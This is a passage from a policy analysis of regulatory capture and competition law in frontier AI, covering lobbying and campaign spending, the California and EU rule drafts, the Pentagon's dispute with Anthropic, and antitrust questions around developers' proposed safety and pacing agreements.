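In an invented example, defeating a rule would save the industry $200 million, and a $2 million campaign would raise the chance of defeat by 5 percentage points. If the industry had four equal companies, each would expect to gain $2.5 million, enough to justify paying for the campaign alone. If it had a hundred, each would expect to gain $100,000 and would prefer to let someone else pay. A trade association can collect money from all hundred, but each still has a reason not to contribute. The public has the same problem on a larger scale, which is why *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) predicts that regulation will drift towards the preferences of concentrated industry groups.

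A regulator that oversees only a few companies depends on them for information about their unreleased models, and its technical staff have few other places to work if they leave. An official who hopes to join a developer later may be reluctant to offend it.

Large companies offset one another's influence only where their interests conflict. They partly do so on chip exports, where Anthropic has publicly supported tighter controls while Nvidia has lobbied against them. But every developer benefits from low fines and confidential reports. Other groups may also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies and the healthcare industry, among others, who may want rules that protect them from it.

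### What 17 interviews found

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, carried out an early study of capture in AI policy. They count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence caused it. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews: two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with American civil society groups and four with European and British ones. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models.

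The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways that companies can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and social events | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting facts | 9 |
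| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 |
| Information overload | 1 |

AI companies set the agenda in part by arguing that regulation would let China win an arms race, or by offering their own safety policies as models for the law. They often influence academia by providing money and computing power. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of a policy article with 17 authors, five of whom had industry affiliations that the article didn't disclose.

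Most of the experts did not think industry had already captured American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence it had. Their main fear was weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to affect competition, and one said regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

The counts show which channels experts noticed, but they don't measure how well those channels work. The sample was small and partly chosen for convenience, and the table may have prompted some answers. No general-purpose AI law was yet being enforced in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the interviews contain little about how companies treat a working regulator.

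### Later studies of news and public comments

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) sorts corporate influence into 27 mechanisms and identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. In those articles, the most common argument for looser rules was that regulation stifles innovation.

The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read, and they acknowledge that it does not measure how much capture exists. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles from their own collection but in only 3 per cent of the 75 Reuters articles they found by a systematic search. Two people read each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking existing laws, such as copyright law, which may be serious misconduct without changing any regulation.

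In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence. They extracted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses did.

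This is evidence against information overload in public comments, a problem that only one expert in the 2024 interviews had mentioned. We can infer little from it about private meetings. Trade associations also cited legal sources more than three times as often as individual businesses did, so companies may leave detailed legal argument to the associations they fund. An agency's reference to a comment is a poor measure of the comment's influence. Tran and colleagues describe earlier research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

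### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set a company record for federal lobbying spending between July and September 2026. Nvidia reported $2.15 million in its filings, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These add up to $5.79 million, while the $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group. The totals differ because of different accounting methods. The companies' figures are not strictly comparable either, because Nvidia uses a definition from tax law and the other two use one from lobbying law.

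Lobbying spending by the newer AI developers has grown quickly from a low base. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, when Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). The older technology companies still spend at least as much as the newer developers. Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter, and Microsoft has spent at least $2 million every quarter since 2021, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*.

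Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. SOMO is a research group that campaigns against corporate power, and its total covers all digital regulation, not only AI. Wei and colleagues cite a similar group's finding that 77 per cent of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

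Election spending in the United States is much larger than lobbying spending, and it funds both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The Leading the Future network wants light federal rules that replace state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports stricter oversight, and half of its money came from Anthropic. The sums raised in the table come from federal records cited in Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, and the spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

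| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million |
| Spent on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million (its own figure) |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41, with two races undecided | 10 |

About $40 million of Public First's money came from Anthropic. Fakti's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* puts the company's lobbying spending at $3.53 million for the first half of 2026, bringing its nine-month total to $5.64 million. A study of lobbying records alone would therefore miss most of Anthropic's political spending.

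The win rates are weak evidence of influence because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. The Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan is more informative. An Anthropic-backed committee spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent $8.3 million opposing him. He lost by 39 per cent to 35, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*. Although the side that spent more lost, a legislator in another state might still conclude that writing an AI law attracts well-funded opposition.

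That kind of deterrence is hard to measure. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* argued in October 2025 that the cryptocurrency industry's political fund owed its reputation mostly to marketing, and that the evidence that it had swung elections was weak.

Lobbying spending can also rise because a company is losing. Lobbyists and policy experts told the *Financial Times* that AI companies wanted a stronger base in Washington, and the rules for releasing models had become a main issue after the government stopped Anthropic's Fable 5, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Record spending had not persuaded Congress to bar state AI laws. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that lobbying disclosures don't show whether the spending changed any decision or which side a company took on the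 bills it listed.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Successive drafts of a law are better evidence because they show what changed and when. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors.

In July 2024 Anthropic sent legislators a letter asking for amendments to California's SB 1047. In August legislators dropped a planned new regulatory agency, limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred, and changed the legal standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". These changes met several, but not all, of Anthropic's requests, and the company then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. The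 legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies to the largest models but imposes much lighter duties. It doesn't require a shutdown capability or an outside audit. An intermediate draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it.

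The opponents of SB 1047 therefore got most of what they wanted on substance, although Wiener did get a law passed. Newsom's veto message had objected to a size threshold, but he accepted one in SB 53, so the lighter duties seem to have mattered more to him than that objection. That doesn't prove he gave in to the companies. After the veto he asked a group of academic experts for advice, and their report favoured transparency, which became the core of SB 53. He may have signed the bill because he trusted their advice.

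Besides large developers, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against SB 1047, arguing that it would hurt small companies and open-weight models. According to two of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, Cédric O, a former French minister, became involved with the new developer Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Mistral had a tiny market share, but it had good connections and appealed to French national pride. Breaking up the largest developers would not remove this kind of influence, and might increase the number of companies asking for exemptions.

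### The EU Code of Practice

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the AI Act left much of the detail on general-purpose models to the Code of Practice because legislators had added these models late and the Act's provisions on them were vague. Thirteen experts began writing the Code in September 2024 and took comments from about 1,000 participants on each draft.

Companies objected strongly to the second draft of the AI Act Code of Practice, published in December 2024. Meta called it "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". The American government later criticised the Code in a letter to the Commission.

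By March 2025, members of the European Parliament were protesting that drafts of the Code on AI models were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law on systemic risks, according to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025). The companies' side largely prevailed on human rights protections, which, Birhane and colleagues write, became optional as successive drafts weakened the Code.

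The firms didn't win every point. The safety and security chapter still calls for outside evaluations, with exceptions, and Meta's refusal to sign suggests it didn't get all the changes it wanted.

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argue that technology companies had better access to the drafters than other participants did (Euronews, April 2025). The Commission denied this (Euronews, June 2025). The groups had also asked the EU's ombudsman to look into consultants on the project who they said had conflicts of interest.

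Even if access was unequal, a draft may have moved towards a company's position for another reason. The drafters were also under pressure from a Commission that wanted Europe to be more competitive, a hostile American government and a tight deadline. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's warning that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not establish capture. A change would be stronger evidence if only companies had requested it, it came soon after a private meeting, and the drafters gave no independent reason for it. Publishing every comment and meeting record alongside each draft would make such changes much easier to find.

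### When large developers ask for regulation

Some large developers now support safety laws. One common explanation is that they want rules that smaller rivals can't afford. Another is that they think AI is dangerous and don't trust their competitors to be careful. The experts in the 2024 interviews disagreed about the motive. One thought some companies put public safety first, while another said companies would like the law to require what they already do, so that only their competitors have to spend more.

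How much a safety law favours large companies depends on its details. If complying costs $10 million a year, that is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a company with $20 billion and 2 per cent for one with $500 million. But the revenue threshold in the American state laws exempts most start-ups from the heavier duties. A company trying to keep out newcomers would ask for a licence that everyone needs, so support for these laws is weaker evidence of that motive. The laws could still burden a mid-sized rival just above the threshold.

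Developers' positions on two California proposals would be a useful test of their motives. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends a similar exchange, partly on the grounds that a central regulator is easy to capture. A self-interested developer might well support SB 813 for the legal protection alone, especially if it could choose a lenient certifier. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and meet standards of conduct. It offered developers no such protection, so supporting it would be better evidence of sincerity if the developer also accepted a duty to be audited.

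Companies' private conduct reveals more than their public endorsements. Wei and colleagues cite reports that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. A sincere company would ask for the same provisions in public and in private, accept rules that cost it more than they cost its rivals, and support enough staff for the regulator to enforce them. It would also keep supporting a rule after falling behind in the market, when the rule no longer protected its lead.

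Anthropic's campaign spending can be read as sincere support for regulation or as self-interest. $40 million is a large sum to spend on a cause that would also bind the donor, but the company sells itself as the careful developer, and stricter rules might help it commercially. Public First also transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener's successful campaign for Congress, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Some legislators who will write federal AI law have therefore received support from a developer that the law would cover. They favored stricter regulation before receiving that support, but it could still matter if they later had to decide whether to punish Anthropic.

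### The Defense Department and Anthropic

Governments also buy AI, and a developer whose products have few substitutes could use that position to resist their demands. A 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department tested this. Anthropic would not drop its objections to the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, and the department began removing Claude from its systems.

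Two courts then reached different results under different laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, found that one supply chain risk designation of Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Lin wrote that the government wanted to make a public example of the company for criticising it, and she saw no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

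In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it performing tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. Anthropic's conduct mattered legally, whatever its motives. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, said the law did not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The ruling lets the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in Pentagon work, but does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government.

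The majority treats dependence on a developer as a security problem because the developer can change what a hosted model will do for its customers. But the department could still act, and it started removing Claude within months. That would have been harder if no other company had offered a comparable model, so competition among developers protected the government's freedom to punish one of them.

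The government used that freedom against Anthropic, which was refusing to remove restrictions, citing safety. A developer that needs government contracts now has a reason to promise fewer restrictions than Anthropic did, whatever a safety regulator might prefer.

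## Competition law and safety agreements among a few developers

Competing developers could ease the pressure to race by agreeing to keep the same safety limits. Concentration makes such an agreement easier to reach and to check, because four companies form only six pairs that have to trust each other, while twenty form 190. For the same reason, concentration makes a cartel easier to form, and customers have few other suppliers if the members use safety as an excuse to sell less or shut out newcomers.

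### Forbidden agreements and permitted collaboration

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between companies, forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". The Supreme Court reads this as covering only unreasonable restraints, which courts identify using two tests, according to the law firm Holland & Knight. Some agreements are illegal "per se", meaning a court won't consider arguments about their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or limit output, if they do nothing except restrict competition. Courts judge most other collaboration under the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against the harm.

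Safety alone may not count as a benefit to competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous structures. The Court held that companies can't defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In 1990 it ruled that lawyers in Washington, D.C., had organized an illegal boycott when they refused to take new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. The Court treated the boycott as illegal per se, even though better pay might well have improved the defence those people received.

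Companies have a better defence if the restriction is an ancillary restraint, meaning that it is a minor part of a useful joint project and reasonably necessary for it. Suppose three developers pool their experts to test each other's models for the ability to design viruses, and agree not to release a model until its 30-day test is over. The delay serves the test, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason. If they agreed to wait 30 days without testing anything, the delay would not be ancillary, because there would be no joint project for it to serve.

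The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint research some protection from antitrust liability. Courts must judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government pay only actual damages if they lose in court, instead of the usual triple damages. Holland & Knight considers this only partial protection for developers that want to slow development together.

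### Sharing threat information

Developers face the least antitrust risk when they warn each other about attacks. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, their statement covers technical details such as the signs of an attack and defences against it. It distinguishes these from sensitive commercial information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategy.

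AI developers could draw the same distinction. If OpenAI discovers a new way past safeguards, it can send Anthropic the technique and the filter that blocks it. It should leave out the release date of its next model, because Anthropic doesn't need that date to stop the attack.

### A common testing standard and Project Glasswing

A shared safety test carries more antitrust risk than a warning, because it can determine which products reach customers. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire-safety association's meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit out of the association's model code, and narrowly won the vote. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the association's role in writing safety codes did not shield the steel conduit makers from antitrust liability.

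Frontier developers could hold back rivals by agreeing on a safety test that their own models pass. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when, or whether, a rival's model clears it. An independent body that sets the threshold could reduce this risk by admitting smaller firms as members and publishing its reasons. Each developer would also need to decide for itself what to do with the test results.

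According to AI Central, an April 2026 analysis in *ProMarket* argued that Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It said that members share sensitive technical information and get exclusive access to a model far more capable than any on public sale, and that AI companies have a record of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access.

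The objection is plausible, but American law generally lets a company acting alone choose its customers, so Anthropic could lawfully refuse to sell Mythos to a particular firm. A plaintiff would need evidence of an agreement, for example that Google or Microsoft had helped decide which of their competitors to leave out. Anthropic has since admitted many more organisations, which makes a plan to exclude rivals less likely. It could reduce the legal risk further by publishing its admission criteria and keeping existing members out of admission decisions.

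### A limit on the pace of development

In a pacing agreement, competing developers agree to limit how fast they advance capability. This carries the greatest legal risk of the three arrangements, because a court could treat it as a simple limit on output. Holland & Knight advise that a court would view a joint promise to slow capability development very differently from joint safety research after which each company sets its own timetable.

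Lawyers disagree about whether a pacing agreement could survive an antitrust challenge. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and qualify as ancillary restraints. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have made their position harder to defend by emphasising the slowdown, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols with later releases as a side effect.

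Lawrence's argument has the advantage of being about output rather than safety, so it avoids the problem that defeated the engineers. Suppose an agreement cuts the industry's output by 10 per cent but lowers the chance of an accident that shuts the industry down from 20 per cent to 5. As a share of full output, the expected output is

without the agreement: 0.80

with the agreement: 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

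The agreement can increase expected output, but if it cuts the chance of an accident from 8 per cent to 2, expected output falls from 0.92 to 0.882. A judge would therefore have to decide how likely a catastrophe is, and experts disagree enormously about that. If the judge applied the per se rule, the court would not consider the calculation at all.

### When rivals agree to be less safe

Competition law can also protect safety, because companies sometimes agree to provide less of it. In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group had run a cartel in technology for cleaning diesel exhaust. Their cars inject a fluid called AdBlue to remove harmful nitrogen oxides. For more than five years the companies coordinated AdBlue tank sizes and how much fluid the cars would use, and assured each other that none would compete by cleaning the exhaust better than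 the law required.

The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, which took away a reason to innovate. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission allowed the companies to develop AdBlue dosing software together and to standardise the opening through which drivers add the fluid, which helped customers by making parts compatible.

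Frontier developers could make a similar agreement, for example by promising each other that none would test its models more thoroughly than the EU's Code of Practice requires, which would turn the legal minimum into a maximum. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a former senior official in the antitrust division, warned that a collective agreement not to deploy safety measures could bring accusations of manipulating quality. Even a regulator that welcomes safety meetings between developers should therefore want to see what they agree there.

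The carmakers settled under European law, so the decision doesn't bind an American court. It is still evidence that a few technically sophisticated competitors can collude to do no more than a safety rule requires.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He argued that developers were using AI to build better AI faster than safety research could keep up, and cited the Hugging Face attack. Holland & Knight set out his three steps:

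1. Each developer gives independent evaluators continuing access to its systems, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Developers in democratic countries coordinate safety standards and limits on development. A model that could break into computer systems at a certain rate, for example, would have to meet specified safety conditions before its developer went further. The limits might also cover training compute and the use of AI to improve AI.
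3. Governments, including undemocratic ones, agree on limits that inspectors can verify.

The first step needs no agreement between competitors, and the third is mainly a matter for diplomacy. Amodei recognised that the second could be legally difficult and suggested that the government mediate the discussions or at least issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

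OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported the essay. Altman soon added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to start work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. On 15 September OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. He saw no need for a waiver and compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*.

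Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic, arguing that developers already have a strong incentive to fix their own models because nobody will buy a dangerous product. That argument applies better to the travel agencies in Tsoy's model than to catastrophic risks.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes the complaint in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*. The plaintiffs allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, and they seek triple damages and an order against the agreement.

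The complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or minutes. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and OpenAI's decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. The complaint adds that Congress has passed no exemption and that no agency ordered the companies to slow down.

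The plaintiffs object to competitors deciding together to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026). They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept a company's right to slow down on its own and to ask the government for regulation or even an exemption. They trace the alleged coordination to a July statement in which senior staff at several developers wrote that competitive pressure kept any one company from slowing down alone.

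Antitrust plaintiffs may struggle to show that there was an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required them to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Altman's only specific promise on 12 September was to admit evaluators, which doesn't limit output. Agreeing that the industry should slow down is different from promising to train a smaller model. Lehane's account of private talks helps plaintiffs more, but Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the talks seemed to concern safety cooperation more than a slowdown.

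The plaintiffs would also have to prove that subscribers lost something, which means estimating how good a model would have been if its developer had moved faster. If they could, the damages might be very large. Suppose 50 million subscribers each paid $240 a year and a slowdown reduced the value of the service by 5 per cent. Their loss would be $600 million, and triple damages would be $1.8 billion. American law lets plaintiffs collect the whole amount from any one conspirator, so even a developer with a small market share would have reason to be careful.

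The companies had not responded to the allegations by 19 September. Antitrust class actions often take years, so a court is unlikely to have decided the main questions by December 2026. The complaint shows that talking publicly about a slowdown creates legal risk, but it is unclear how a court will rule.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Current and former antitrust officials from both parties have mostly argued against an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination would protect the leading companies from challengers. His predecessor, Lina Khan, pointed out that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited developers to bring him specific concerns and mentioned the 2014 statement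 as a model. Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products and can already collaborate legitimately on security.

These officials agree about exemptions, but none has said that a pacing agreement would be lawful. Their position works well for sharing threat information and joint testing, but it offers little reassurance to someone who thinks safety requires a coordinated slowdown.

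Supporters of a safe harbour (a legal guarantee for conduct that meets set conditions) worry that companies avoid even lawful cooperation because they can't predict how a court would rule. Schnabel and Crane (2026) argue in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* for a new law to remove this deterrent to legitimate security work. Former enforcers are not unanimous, as Gail Slater, another former head of the antitrust division, supports the bill introduced by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff.

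Other critics suspect the companies' motives. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being a duopoly that wants an antitrust exemption as a pretext for building a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", though they propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Some smaller technology companies fear that an exemption would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

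Whether a safety agreement among AI developers amounts to a cartel is easier to judge from its terms than from its members' motives. A fixed ceiling on training compute would let smaller developers catch up with the leaders. A limit on annual growth would preserve the leaders' advantage, since a company with four times as much compute as another would still have four times as much after both doubled theirs. An agreement that made every newcomer pay for expensive tests could also protect the leaders. A competition authority could check for such terms before the agreement took effect.

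The companies' requests have been inconsistent. Amodei wanted a narrow waiver and OpenAI said it didn't need one, but *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. A request for broad protection deserves more suspicion than a request to share details of attacks.

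### Guidance from the agencies

Many antitrust specialists favour guidance as a compromise. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel about this in November, and most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One objected to letting agencies trade competition for safety at all, citing the engineers' case. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names, so they are a sample of expert arguments rather than a survey of the profession.

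Developers have less guidance than they had two years ago. The Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson's FTC and the Justice Department asked for comments on new guidelines in early 2026 and stopped taking them in May, but AI Central reports that they had still not issued any guidelines. In September the Justice Department was considering new guidance on AI safety.

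The old guidelines included "safety zones" for some collaborations, and one submission on their replacement proposed protecting joint research by companies with up to 25 per cent of the market. That would do little for frontier AI, because a rule designed for small competitors would leave out the companies whose cooperation matters most for safety. OpenAI's share of spending on generative AI was already well above 25 per cent at the end of 2023, so a research project that included it could have failed the test, depending on how the agencies defined the market.

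The available forms of protection also differ in whom they bind.

| Form of protection | Effect on federal enforcers | Effect on private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| General guidance | Indicates what they are likely to challenge | None, though a judge may find it persuasive |
| Business review letter from the Justice Department | States its current intentions about one proposed project | None, though a judge may find it persuasive |
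| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason applies to qualifying projects | Actual instead of triple damages after notification |
| Exemption passed by Congress | Prevents a case within its terms | Prevents a case within its terms |

An agency that decides not to sue can't stop the subscribers in *Buist* from suing. A government "waiver" would therefore protect the companies much less than the word suggests, unless Congress passed it.

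### The Banks–Schiff bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is the main proposal for such an exemption. Banks, a Republican, and Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay, and a group of representatives introduced a companion bill in the House. The sponsors presented the legislation largely as a defence against Chinese companies that copy American models by collecting their answers. It also covers biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control over advanced AI.

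*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, describes two kinds of conduct that the bill would protect. Companies could share information in good faith if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. They could also agree to delay or limit deployment of high-risk models if they gave written notice first. The notice would go to the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, according to PolicyRisk's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop companies that abused the exemption.

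The bill therefore goes further than the 2014 statement on cyber threats. Under it, two developers that found the same dangerous ability in their unreleased models could agree to hold them back. But the sponsors describe a power to delay deployment, and much of the race takes place in training and internal research. An agreement to cap training compute, which Amodei suggested, would probably not be protected. The companies could withhold models from customers while still using them internally and building more capable ones.

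The words "exclusive purpose" would also matter in court, because a developer usually has several reasons to delay a product, such as a shortage of chips or a wish to keep selling the old version, and a plaintiff would look for emails that mentioned them. *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office, calls the protection an "affirmative defense". A company normally has to prove that it meets the conditions of such a defence, so it may still face an expensive lawsuit.

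*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, stresses that the bill would not protect price fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or monopolisation. The listed supporters include Google, which would benefit directly, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Heritage Foundation's technology centre. The bill would help the largest developers, but such varied support makes it hard to dismiss as their project.

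Reports in September differed on the bill's progress. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, before further negotiations. Bloomberg cited one unnamed person who said the Banks–Schiff text was part of that bill. The defence bill had not become law by early December, so it did not yet protect developers.

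### A common rule from the government

A government can slow all developers without an agreement among them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to agreements, and companies do not form one by obeying the same law. Developers can also lobby together for such a law, because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to government since 1961, even those meant to hurt a competitor. The plaintiffs in *Buist* accept this distinction.

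A binding rule would face different legal challenges from an agreement among developers. A developer could argue that Congress had not given the agency the necessary power, that the agency had ignored evidence, or that the rule violated the Constitution. These disputes can take just as long, but the government would be defending the rule and would have to give public reasons for it, whereas private companies that agree on a pace do not have to explain it to the public.

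Two bills illustrate this approach, though neither sets a general limit on the speed of AI development. The FRONTIER Act would make developers plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept outside reviews. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in September that the bill's Republican sponsor hoped for a committee hearing in November. Anthropic has also given members of Congress its own draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). It would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. It would also bar other federal agencies from suspending models, which would presumably have prevented an order like the one against Fable 5 unless Commerce had first convinced a judge.

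Informal government encouragement protects companies much less than a law does. In 1940 oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices told the Supreme Court that federal officials had known about and approved their programme, but the Court held that this gave them no immunity. The president's support likewise doesn't exempt the companies that signed the White House Accord from the Sherman Act, so they should be careful about what they agree in their regular meetings.

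Even an agreement made through a government can lead to an antitrust investigation. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the Trump administration wanted. The Justice Department investigated whether the four had broken antitrust law, then closed the case in early 2020 without charging anyone. A developer that promised a state government to go beyond federal AI policy could face a similar investigation, and might wait instead for a rule that bound every developer.

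## What banking, aviation, auditing and privacy law show

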